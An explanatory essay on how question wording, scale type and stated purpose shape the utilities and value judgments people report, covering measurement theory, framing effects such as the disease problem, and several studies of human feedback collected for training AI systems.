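# How question wording shapes the utilities and value judgments people report

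## Utilities, value judgments and the questions used to obtain them

Many decisions rest on numbers that come from asking people how good or bad things are. Health economists ask the public how bad it would be to live with a given illness. Charity evaluators ask donors to weigh a life saved against a rise in income, and AI developers ask paid workers which of two chatbot answers is better. Researchers use the term elicitation for obtaining a person's values or preferences by asking questions. The person who answers is the evaluator. Answers vary with the wording of the question and the form of the reply, even when the thing being valued stays the same. A more basic difficulty is that different questions produce different kinds of number, and some of the arithmetic people do on those numbers is invalid.

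### One evaluator, four questions

Suppose an evaluator compares Programme A, which would pay for cataract surgery for 100 people, with Programme B, which would give hearing aids to 100 people. She picks A when asked to choose between them, and gives A an 8 and B a 6 when asked to rate them on a scale from 0 to 10. She says "twice" when asked how many times better A is, and 250 when asked how many people B would have to reach to be as good as A.

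The choice tells a researcher only which programme the evaluator ranks higher, since she would pick A whether the gap were huge or tiny. Her ratings put the gap at two points, but that is informative only if a point is worth the same everywhere on her scale, and another evaluator's 8 may mean something quite different. "Twice" is a stronger statement, and it needs a starting point, which the question did not specify. She probably meant twice as far above doing nothing, but she may have had in mind some minimum that any funded programme ought to reach. The last question uses matching, in which the respondent names the amount that would make two options equally good. Her answer of 250 is an exchange rate between the two kinds of help for programmes of roughly this size. Turning it into a statement about value requires a further assumption about how value grows with the number of people helped.

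Her answers may be consistent, even though 8 divided by 6 is about 1.3 and the other two answers suggest 2 and 2.5. If a rating of 0 does not mean "no benefit", the ratio of her two ratings is not meaningful. The 2 and the 2.5 are compatible if she thinks that B's value rises more slowly than the number of people it reaches, so that 250 hearing aids do twice as much good as 100. She may also have answered carelessly, or the form of each question may have swayed her. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the four answers alone.

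### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) classified scales by which changes to their numbers preserve the information in them. On an ordinal scale, such as his example of mineral hardness, only the order matters, so one can make any change that preserves it. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts, and one can replace every number x with ax + b, where a is positive. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so one can only multiply by a positive constant, as in converting inches to feet.

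Temperature shows why the zero matters. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so the second temperature is twice the first only in Celsius. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice the rise from 10 to 15 on both scales, because converting between them doesn't change the ratios of differences.

Evaluators' ratings are usually ordinal, but researchers usually average them. Stevens thought these averages were wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale were unequal, but he saw little point in banning a practice that often gave useful results. *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal Nor Interval*, a work in the philosophy of science, finds that the practice is routine in psychology, economics and medicine, and argues that the ordinal/interval division is too blunt.

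In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) proved that averaging whole-number ratings of computer-written text can reverse an evaluator's real preference, even if she treats all the steps on the scale as equal. Suppose she rounds her private value for each story up to a whole number. One system writes two stories worth 3.0 each to her, and she rates both 3. Another writes stories worth 2.1 and 3.1, which she rates 3 and 4. Her true averages are 3.0 and 2.6, but her average ratings are 3 and 3.5, so the system she values less scores higher. Rounding can cause this reversal only when the true averages are within a point of each other, which is common when a new system modestly improves on an old one.

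### What a utility number fixes

A utility is a number assigned to an outcome so that better outcomes get higher numbers. The order of the numbers is enough to describe choices between outcomes that are sure to happen, but not choices between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two gambles. An even chance of utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, so it ranks above an even chance of 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. If only the order of the numbers matters, the 5 can be relabeled as 10, which raises the second gamble's average to 5 and reverses the ranking.

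John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, following a suggestion by Frank Ramsey, used gambles to get a richer scale. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She compares Bangkok for certain with a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is varied until she finds the two options equally good. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, and Amsterdam is assigned a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok's utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

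Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences over lotteries meet four conditions:

- She can compare any two lotteries.
- Her ranking contains no cycles.
- For any option ranked between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.
- Mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison, in the same proportion, never changes her preference.

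For such a person, the lottery with the higher expected utility is always the one she prefers. The theorem does not fix the numbers completely. If u describes her preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. In other words, von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is an interval scale. Here are three equally correct utility functions for the traveller:

| Utility function | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | Cardiff divided by Bangkok |
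|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 4u + 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| u − 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |

All three rank every possible gamble over these cities in the same way. "Cardiff has twice the utility of Bangkok" is true only in the last row, so it reflects the choice of zero and not the traveller's preferences. Ratios of differences do reflect those preferences, and they are the same in every row. The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok, for example, is always three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. Arbital's *Utility function*, an online encyclopedia entry, gives a similar example in which the interval from vanilla to chocolate ice cream is 60% of the interval from no ice cream to vanilla.

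This can also repair the question about the two programmes. If "neither programme goes ahead" counts as zero, then "A is twice as good" means that going from neither programme to A is twice the improvement of going from neither to B. That is a ratio of differences, and the evaluator can mean something definite by it.

The same freedom prevents comparisons between people. Two travellers may both put Bangkok at 3/4 even though Cardiff is a dream come true for one and only the least bad option for the other. Giving everyone the same scale does not fix this because, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out, one evaluator may keep all her scores between 0 and 10 while another stays between 90 and 100. They build on a 2003 result by Boutilier, which requires evaluators to agree on the best and worst outcomes and give them the same numbers before their utilities are averaged. This is feasible for translation,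 where a researcher can supply a correct and an incorrect version, but much less so for stories.

### Preferences, value judgments, forecasts and prices

The question "Which programme is better?" can elicit several things, including a preference. Most philosophers understand a preference as a judgment that one option is more desirable or more worth choosing. This judgment helps to explain what the person does. Some economists use the word for the pattern of choices itself, a view known as revealed preference theory. The difference matters when someone has no view but has to choose, because under the economists' definition her choice still counts as a preference.

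A value judgment is a judgment of how good or important something is, and it can differ from what the evaluator wants. She may judge that A does more good and still prefer that B go ahead, because her mother is losing her hearing. A forecast is a prediction of what will happen, such as how many people will still wear their hearing aids after a year. Forecasts are not values, but they affect nearly every rating. Two evaluators with identical values will rate B differently if only one of them expects most of the hearing aids to go unused.

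Willingness to pay differs from the other measures because it depends on income and on what else the money could buy. A rich evaluator may offer more for B than a poor one who cares about it more. The amount also depends on whether the person is buying or selling. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews gambling experiments in which researchers asked for the most a person would pay to play a gamble or the least she would accept to sell it. These two amounts need not be equal.

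### Asking people and watching them

Researchers can also try to infer values from behaviour instead of asking questions. According to a reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong, this method assumes that people behave consistently, which they often do not. Two computer scientists, Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen, wrote algorithms that tolerate inconsistency by treating inconsistent choices as random deviations from an underlying "true" utility function. Behaviour also depends on beliefs as well as values, so a person who never buys a smoke alarm may care little about the danger or may think a fire unlikely.

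Researchers still ask people what they value because, for many outcomes, there is no behaviour to observe. Hardly anyone has had to choose between giving a hundred strangers cataract surgery and giving them hearing aids. Where people's choices have been recorded, they mostly show what people wanted for themselves, given the prices they faced and the information they had.

AI developers ask people for judgments for a related reason. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect people's comparisons of its answers and use them to fit a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer. Finally,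 they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. In the usual reward model, the probability that an evaluator prefers answer i to answer j is 1/(1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)), where r is the score. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so reward scores have no natural zero either. RLHF is now one of several stages in the later training of language models.

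### What an answer contains

A simple model covers all these cases:

answer = target value + effect of the question + random error

The target is exactly what the researcher wants to measure, including whose standard applies. The effect of the question is what its wording, place in the questionnaire, reply format or stated purpose adds to answers in general. Random error comes from slips and passing moods, and averages out to zero.

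Suppose the target value is 60 on a scale of 100, the question pushes answers up by 8, and individual errors have a standard deviation of 20. The average of 400 answers then has a standard error of 20/√400 = 1 and will almost certainly fall between 65 and 71. Adding evaluators would make the average more precise, but it would still be centered on 68 rather than 60. Suppose a second wording pushes answers down by 4, so that its average is near 56. From the gap of about 12, a researcher could conclude that at least one wording distorts the answers, but not which one or by how much.

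*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the standard account of RLHF as treating disagreement between evaluators as noise around a fixed underlying preference. This is equivalent to setting the model's middle term to zero.

Random error can be large, and it is not always harmless. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an evaluator who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a chatbot's greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, the less consistent evaluators gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent ones. Pure noise would not produce this gap. Part of it may arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, but either way the terms of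 the model are not always independent. The model also assumes that a target value exists before anyone asks, which some psychologists doubt.

Elicitation is clean if the answers depend on the evaluator's judgment of the target and not on features of the question that leave the target unchanged. In the model, the middle term is then zero for every such feature, though random error may remain.

Two requirements follow, description invariance and procedure invariance. Description invariance requires that equivalent descriptions of an option get the same answer. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, treat it as a principle underlying the rational theory of choice. People violate it when their answers change because a doctor speaks of survivors instead of deaths. Procedure invariance requires that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference order,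 much as a pan balance and a spring scale agree on which of two stones is heavier. A person violates it if she chooses one gamble but puts a higher price on the other. Slovic writes that without both kinds of invariance, a person's preferences cannot be represented as the maximisation of utility. Neither requirement covers questions about different things, such as "How good is this for the patient?" and "How good is this for the taxpayer?", whose answers ought to differ.

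Invariance is necessary but not sufficient for clean elicitation. If the evaluator took "better" to mean "better managed", she would rank A above B in all four questions, under any rewording that kept her reading intact, and again a year later. Because she would make the same error each time, comparing versions of the question would not reveal it. Ghafouri and colleagues make this point about the word "helpful", which one evaluator may read as "informative", another as "emotionally supportive" and a third as something one can act on. Even if each evaluator is perfectly consistent, the average of their ratings combines three different quantities. To detect such a misreading, a researcher has to ask evaluators what they took the word to mean, or check whether groups who agree on related items disagree on this one.

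## Saying what is to be judged, by whose standard and for what use

An evaluator who takes "better" to mean "better managed" is answering a question the researcher did not mean to ask. Researchers can prevent much of this misunderstanding by stating the target in the question. The evaluator needs to know what she is judging and whose standard to apply, and how she thinks her answer will be used often matters too.

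### Ambiguity and framing effects

An ambiguous question such as "Which programme is better?" can mean better for the patients or better for the taxpayers, and an evaluator who ranks the programmes differently on the two readings has made no mistake. In a framing effect, she gives different answers to the same question, as when she favours cataract surgery after reading that it succeeds in 90 cases out of 100 but opposes it after reading that it fails in 10 out of 100.

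When a respondent answers two versions of a question differently, a researcher can investigate why by showing her both versions and her answers. If she can explain why both answers should stand, the versions probably asked about different things. If she wants to change one of them, the wording probably swayed her. This check can be wrong because people can invent a reason afterwards.

If two wordings push answers in opposite directions, averaging over them may cancel part of the framing effect, but averaging doesn't fix a question that people interpret in different ways. Suppose half the evaluators think of the patients and rate the surgery at 80, while the other half think of the taxpayers and rate it at 40. The average of 60 measures neither judgment, and it would fall if more people happened to think of the taxpayers, even if nobody's values changed.

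People can agree closely in their judgments and still misread the question. Sameki, Barua and Paritosh (2016), in *Rigorously Collecting Commonsense Judgments for Complex Question-Answer Content*, describe two rounds in which paid workers judged 500 questions and answers from the website Stack Exchange. In the earlier round, workers were asked whether each question was "open-ended". One question was about whether to stay in a postdoc for one year or two, and all three workers who judged it said it was not open-ended, apparently because a few words would answer it. The researchers had used the term to mean that the asker wanted to explore a subject. When they spelled this out in the later round, four out of five workers put the same question in the open-ended group. Yet agreement about which questions were open-ended fell from 0.81 to 0.52 across the whole dataset, where 1 is perfect agreement.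 The researchers had also removed the instructions and examples, so the new wording may not be the only cause of the fall.

They also accidentally changed what workers were judging when they simplified one question. They replaced "How well do you understand the asker's intent?" with "How clear is this question to you?", and the ratings dropped. A worker can see roughly what an asker wants without understanding the technical terms. The correlation between workers' ratings and their ticking a box for unfamiliar terms went from −0.14 to −0.48. This suggests that the new question measured something closer to full comprehension, so it would have been a mistake to treat the drop as a framing effect.

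### Several questions in one word

"Value" is ambiguous in at least two ways. It can mean benefit to the evaluator or benefit to everyone. It can also mean something's total contribution or its counterfactual contribution, which is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose a cataract programme restores sight to 100 people, 70 of whom a hospital would have treated anyway. Its total contribution is 100 patients and its counterfactual contribution is 30. A programme that treats 50 people whom nobody else would have treated has a smaller total contribution but a larger counterfactual one. Similarly, an "important" problem may be one that harms many people or one on which further work would achieve a lot. Participants in a study of how to value research were unsure what "value" meant.

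"Better" can refer to an outcome or to the decision that led to it. A surgeon who ignores a clear warning and gets lucky has made a bad decision with a good outcome, so two evaluators who agree on all the facts may rate that surgeon very differently.

The word "helpful" causes a similar problem in AI training. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to lose ten kilograms in a week. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a definition on which a helpful system redirects ill-informed requests, so explaining the danger and proposing a slower plan would count as helpful. Under the rating instructions in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), raters leave safety and moral responsibility out of the helpfulness score. A detailed crash diet could then score higher than the warning, and a reply without depth or detail scores 0 whether or not it raises a safety issue. This narrower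 definition suits a developer who collects safety ratings separately. Both definitions are usable, but raters who see only the word "helpful" may follow either one or a definition of their own.

### Whose standard the evaluator applies

Even a precise criterion leaves open whose view of it should count. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can play in AI training. In the extension role, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, and the designers can overrule any answer they disagree with. In the evidence role, annotators supply information the designers lack, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Designers who ignore this information are being irrational, much like someone who ignores a witness. In the authority role, annotators have some right to settle the matter because they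 represent the public, as a legislature does, and their answers bind the designers to some degree even if the designers remain unconvinced.

Coyne gives sample wordings that point towards each role, and argues that the role determines how to check the answers and combine them:

| Role | Sample wording | Suitable checks | Combining answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which best fits company policy?" | Match with the designers' own labels; agreement among annotators | A single yes or no is usually enough |
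| Evidence about a fact | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Agreement among annotators | A single yes or no is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Neither of these | The percentage who say yes |
| Authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Neither of these | A question of fairness, with majority rule as a starting point |

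Suppose that 60% of annotators say yes. If they are extending the designers' judgment, the label is yes and the other 40% are noise. If they are giving evidence about a fact, the label is also yes, and Condorcet's jury theorem explains why a narrow majority can be good evidence. With 101 annotators who are each independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if the target is the community's view, the 60% is the finding, and reducing it to yes discards most of the information. If the annotators have authority, somebody has to decide whether a bare majority may bind the rest, especially when the same minority loses every time.

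The role annotators play also determines who they should be. A developer who wants them to extend her own judgment should hire people who think as she does. Annotators who answer questions of fact should be experts, and those who exercise authority should be a random or representative group. It is therefore incoherent, for example, for a company to credit its annotators with public authority and also dismiss those who disagree with its staff.

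OpenAI acknowledged in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, that the system was learning the researchers' own preferences, and the team marked down prospective annotators who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Yet OpenAI told annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. Coyne thinks that some annotators will therefore guess at company policy, some will consult their own values and others will think of the public. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suggests that it partly explains why annotators often disagree. This is plausible, but Coyne's evidence is a reading of published instructions, and Coyne calls for experiments on how instructions affect annotators.

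Coyne would choose the role question by question. Judging whether a stated dose of medicine is correct requires evidence about a fact, while judging whether repeating a popular song's words is offensive requires evidence about a community. A chatbot's tone is mostly for its designers to decide. Whether it should say who won the 2020 US election is a matter for authority, because refusing to answer affects the public, even though there is a fact about who won. Coyne notes that even "helpfulness" breaks down into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and recommends collecting judgments on separate dimensions by separate procedures. Somebody then has to decide how much each dimension counts, which Coyne admits raises the question of whose standard applies again.

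### Asking what most people would say

Third-person questions are attractive because people give more uniform answers to them. In their later round, Sameki and colleagues had workers rate from 0 to 100 how interesting they found each question, and then how interesting they thought other people might find it. In most of the 18 subject areas, the workers' guesses about other people were higher than their own ratings, and they also varied less from worker to worker. The researchers took this as strong evidence that third-person wording yields more consistent and "bias-free" responses.

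The results support the claim about consistency but not the one about bias. If the workers were typical of internet users, the average of their own ratings would estimate how interesting internet users find the questions, and their higher guesses about other people would be too high. If they were not typical, the guesses might be right, but the study did not measure other people's interest independently. Consistent guesses are not necessarily accurate, because people who share a mistaken idea of the public will also agree with one another.

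A third-person question elicits a prediction of other people's views. This is useful if the researcher wants evidence about a community, but it is a bad substitute for the evaluator's own judgment and can hide a minority's views. Suppose 30% of people find an expression offensive, and everybody knows this. If a researcher asks people whether they find it offensive themselves, 30% will say yes, but nobody will say yes if she asks whether most people would.

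### Judging an outcome or a decision

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the wording of a question could direct evaluators to outcomes or to decisions. Participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle gains 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the trip. It loses 1 point for each ordinary move, or 2 on brick, and a coin on a square adds 1.

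An algorithm that learns from such comparisons has to assume something about how people make them. Write V*(s) for the most points the vehicle can expect to earn from position s onwards if it drives as well as possible. Write Q*(s, a) for what it can expect if it first takes action a and then drives as well as possible. The researchers considered three quantities that evaluators might be comparing:

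- **Partial return** is the sum of the points earned on the path, r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ.
- **Regret** is the sum of V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) over the moves, which is the total expected loss from moves that were not the best available.
- **Change in expected return** is the sum of the points earned, plus V*(end of path), minus V*(start of path).

In each case, the algorithm calculates the probability of preferring one path from how much better it scores than the other, using the same formula as the usual reward model in RLHF. Lower regret counts as a better score.

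Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from its destination on ordinary road. The first five moves lose a point each and the last earns 50, so the best possible total is 45. One path goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin on the third. The other goes three moves towards the destination.

| | Path to the coin | Path towards the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 − 1 + 0 = −2 | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 |
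| Best possible points from the end of the path | 42 | 48 |
| Change in expected return | −2 + 42 − 45 = −5 | −3 + 48 − 45 = 0 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |

The path to the coin is ahead by one point when measured by partial return, and the formula predicts that 73% of choices will favour it. The other path is ahead by 5 points when measured by regret, and the formula then predicts that more than 99% of choices will favour that one. An algorithm that assumes the wrong quantity could infer that the evaluator likes coins more than deliveries.

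Without chance events, regret is the change in expected return with its sign reversed. The two can differ when luck plays a part. In a further experiment, the researchers added tunnels that carry the vehicle to another tunnel at random, without deducting points. Suppose a tunnel is equally likely to lead to a place worth 48 points or one worth 40, and staying on the road is worth 42. Entering is the best move because it is worth 44 on average, so its regret is zero whatever the outcome. The expected return, however, rises by 4 after good luck and falls by 4 after bad luck.

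After the participants learned the rules and the points, the researchers randomly assigned them to different questions. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to direct attention to partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to direct it to regret. In the version with tunnels, they hoped that "Which path do you prefer to start with?" would elicit the change in expected return. They had chosen the wordings for the version without tunnels by voting among themselves.

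Each participant judged 50 pairs of paths. Only nine people took part in each condition without tunnels, and only ten in each condition with them. In other experiments, the researchers trained people to apply one of the rules or displayed the relevant quantity beside each path. The percentages below show how often people chose the path that the intended rule favours.

| What the researchers changed | Intended rule | People (changed/control) | Control | Changed | Significant at 5%? |
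|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Partial return | 9/9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| Question | Regret | 9/9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | No |
| Question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10/10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | No |
| Question, with tunnels | Regret | 10/10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | No |
| Training | Partial return | 10/10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes |
| Training | Regret | 10/10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Quantity on screen | Partial return | 39/42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
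| Quantity on screen | Regret | 43/42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |

Wording alone clearly changed answers only when the question asked about immediate outcomes, and then by about ten percentage points. On a finer measure, which accounts for how strongly each model predicts each choice, all four wordings shifted answers in the intended direction, but again only the shift from the question about immediate outcomes was significant. The question about decision-making may have had little effect partly because "Which path do you prefer?" already leads people to judge the decision, as the control group's 69.9% suggests.

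Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" unintentionally moved answers towards regret, and the effect was significant. People may have read "to start with" as referring to a choice made before anyone knows where the tunnel leads, in which case they were judging the decision.

These results are fragile. The researchers excluded 33 of the 60 participants in the experiment without tunnels for failing comprehension or attention checks, so the findings describe people who understood the game well. The significance tests count each comparison separately, although each person made about 50 of them and one person's answers tend to be similar. With nine people in a group, two or three with unusual habits could produce much of a ten-point gap. The evidence for training and for displaying the quantity is stronger because most of those effects are larger. However, the trained groups also got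 a question that named the rule, such as "which path has the highest score so far?"

Training did not always carry over to a new setting. When people learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged paths in a space game with different points, conformity to partial return rose from 60.0% to 86.3%, but conformity to regret stayed at about 73%. People trained in regret found it harder to concentrate and to work out the regret of a path, and the researchers suspect that fatigue cancelled the effect of the training.

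### Measuring people or steering them

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to change only how people translate their values into answers, not the values themselves. This is their reply to the objection that a developer who chooses an algorithm and then coaches people until their answers suit it is no longer measuring. The change is like stating income after tax instead of before tax, which doesn't alter how much someone earned.

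The reply works well for their experiments because the rules of the game fixed what everything was worth. The researchers also considered whether their methods had merely taught people the points more thoroughly. If so, one group's answers should have fitted every model best, but each group's answers generally fitted the model the researchers had aimed at for that group.

Outside a game, evaluators have no list of points, so a developer cannot easily check that their values stayed the same while the mapping changed. People may also follow a rule they do not accept. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained to choose by partial return rated their agreement with their rule at 4.2 on average, while those trained to choose by regret averaged 6.3. The partial-return group's answers are good evidence about which path had more points so far, but poor evidence about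 which path these people thought better. Presenting the answers as these people's own judgments of the paths would mislead readers.

So the objection applies to developers who choose a wording because it yields convenient answers and then call those answers people's preferences. Asking a narrower question is fine if the developer reports the answers as answers to that question. The accident with "to start with" shows a further practical difficulty, since developers may not know which mapping their wording has produced.

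### What evaluators assume about the agent

Judging a decision also requires an assumption about who will carry it out. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one. If the inland road has a value of zero for any driver, and success on the cliff road gains as much as failure loses, the cliff road is better only for a driver who succeeds more than half the time. An evaluator who approves the cliff road because she imagines a perfect driver may therefore train a clumsy driver to take it.

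The researchers therefore replaced the perfect driver in the regret model with the driver the evaluator has in mind. In simulations on a small grid with cliffs, they varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the simulated evaluator believed it did. When the agent never moved at random, it scored an average of 7.9 if the evaluator believed this and 3.5 if the evaluator believed it moved at random half the time. When the agent did move at random half the time, it scored −7.4 if the evaluator's belief was accurate and −8.5 if the evaluator assumed perfect control. Accurate beliefs usually gave the best results, but when the agent moved at random a tenth of the time, evaluators who assumed perfect control produced the better agent.

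They also showed real people a video of a self-driving car that either drove well or drifted across lanes and crashed, while a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, quickly in one clip and more cautiously in the other. With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crash video favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if one person is picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash video is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious.

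Neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. The study therefore supports the claim that opposite impressions of an agent lead to different preferences, but it does not measure how accurate ordinary evaluators' assumptions are. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators what the agent can currently do. They consider this manipulation if the demonstrations are unrepresentative. A developer who hides the agent's crashes is manipulating the evaluators, even if every clip is genuine.

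### What the answers are for

People also change their answers when they know that the answers will train an AI system. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other player rejects the split. Participants responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10, and one randomly chosen round affected their bonus. About half of the 213 participants were told that their choices would train an AI that they would meet in a later session. This group rejected more of the offers of $3 or less than the control group did, and so gave up money. The two groups treated higher offers alike.

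Participants who rejected low offers may have done so to get better offers for themselves later. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they told one group that only other people would face the AI. This group rejected low offers about as often as the group that expected to face the AI themselves, and both groups did so more often than the control group. Self-interest alone does not explain this, although people may have hoped that strangers would do the same for them.

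The training groups saw a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder and the control group did not, so a feeling of being watched could explain part of the difference. The participants also did not know how the AI would learn from their choices, so they had to guess what a rejection would teach it. Further work by the same team supports the general finding. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people changed their behaviour to instil habits in an AI. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), the change persisted even after the researchers told participants that their decisions no longer trained anything.

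Whether this counts as a distortion depends on what the developer wants to learn. The same person can sensibly give different answers to "Would you accept $2?" and "Should an AI learn that people accept $2?" People who think they are teaching an AI will give the wrong answer if the developer wants to know how they behave in ordinary life. But if the developer wants their view of how the system should behave, telling them that they are teaching it may produce a better answer. People who train AI systems usually know they are doing so, so developers can seldom keep the use secret. The question therefore has to specify whether people should report what they would choose for themselves or what the system should learn.

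## Framing: different descriptions of the same outcome

A framing effect is a change in people's answers when the same options are described in different words. It can occur even if an evaluator knows what she is judging, by whose standard and for what use. To demonstrate one, a researcher must give comparable groups of people different but accurate descriptions of the same outcomes, with the same probabilities.

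Much research on "framing" studies differences in emphasis, which do not meet this definition. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives the example of aid to the poor, which a politician can present as a humanitarian act or as a problem for the budget. These presentations raise different considerations, so people who respond to them differently have not violated description invariance. By one count, about 60% of 380 papers on framing from 1997 to 2007 studied differences of this kind, and only about 20% compared equivalent descriptions.

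Equivalent descriptions can present the outcomes of a gamble as gains or losses. They can also state a single attribute in positive or negative terms, such as "80% lean" or "20% fat" for meat, or describe a change from a different starting point.

### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between Program A, under which "200 people will be saved", and Program B, which had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 chose between Program C, under which "400 people will die", and Program D, which had a one-third chance of no deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths. Programs A and C have the same outcome, as do B and D.

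| Description | Chose the sure option | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 22% | 78% |

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose between gambles. According to this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point. A change matters less the further it is from that point, so the step from winning $10 to $20 feels bigger than the step from $110 to $120. This diminishing sensitivity applies to losses too. Losses also weigh more than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion.

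The word "saved" encourages people to start from 600 deaths and count survivors, and "die" encourages them to start from no deaths. In a later version of the theory, fitted to choices about money, a gain of x has the value x^0.88 and a loss of x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88. Applying it to lives is only an illustration, but it gives the observed pattern:

| Description | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
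| Lives saved | v(200) = 106 | 1/3 × v(600) = 93 |
| Deaths | v(−400) = −439 | 2/3 × v(−600) = −418 |

Diminishing sensitivity alone explains the different choices in this example. Loss aversion multiplies both numbers in the bottom row by 2.25, so it cannot change which is larger. Loss aversion matters when people compare a gain with a loss. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of more than 600 estimates in which losses weighed about 1.96 times as much as gains on average. Prospect theory also assumes that people give moderate and high probabilities too little weight. This reduces the weight of each gamble's main outcome, which further favours the sure gain and the risky loss.

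### Replications

The effect is real, but it is usually smaller than the 50-percentage-point gap found in 1981. A meta-analysis of more than 40 studies found that 63% chose the sure gain and 41% the sure loss, a gap of 22 points. The Many Labs project, which repeated the experiment with 6,344 people in 36 samples and reported every result, found an effect of d = 0.60, meaning the two groups differed by 0.60 standard deviations. This is roughly the difference between 36% and 64% of people choosing an option.

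Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, put the question to 88,181 people in 47 countries and found a framing effect of d = 0.69. The effect was larger among people who were more worried about the virus. The sample came from social media and was nearly three-quarters women, so it does not represent those countries' populations, but it shows that the effect is not limited to North American students. The effect also does not depend on the problem being new to people. In *Online panels in social science research*, 73.7% of workers on the website Mechanical Turk chose the sure option when they read about lives saved, and 41.0% did when they read about deaths. About a quarter of them had seen the problem before, and the effect did not differ for them.

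One recent replication failed. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, rewrote the problem as a decision about COVID-19 rules and gave it to 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020. Answers to the two descriptions differed by only about five points, which was not significant. Gaines had written "save 200 of those 600 people", which puts the total next to the number saved and may have made the arithmetic more obvious. But this wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the answers to the version about deaths departed most from the original results. Most of the 11 other pandemic estimates that Gaines collected were at least as large as the Many Labs result, so this one failure is weak evidence against the effect.

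The evidence on moral judgments is harder to interpret. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Experiments that gave each description to a different group had an average effect of d = 0.50. Many results were barely statistically significant, which suggests that researchers or journals had discarded weaker ones. A statistical correction that added 93 hypothetical missing results lowered the estimate to 0.22.

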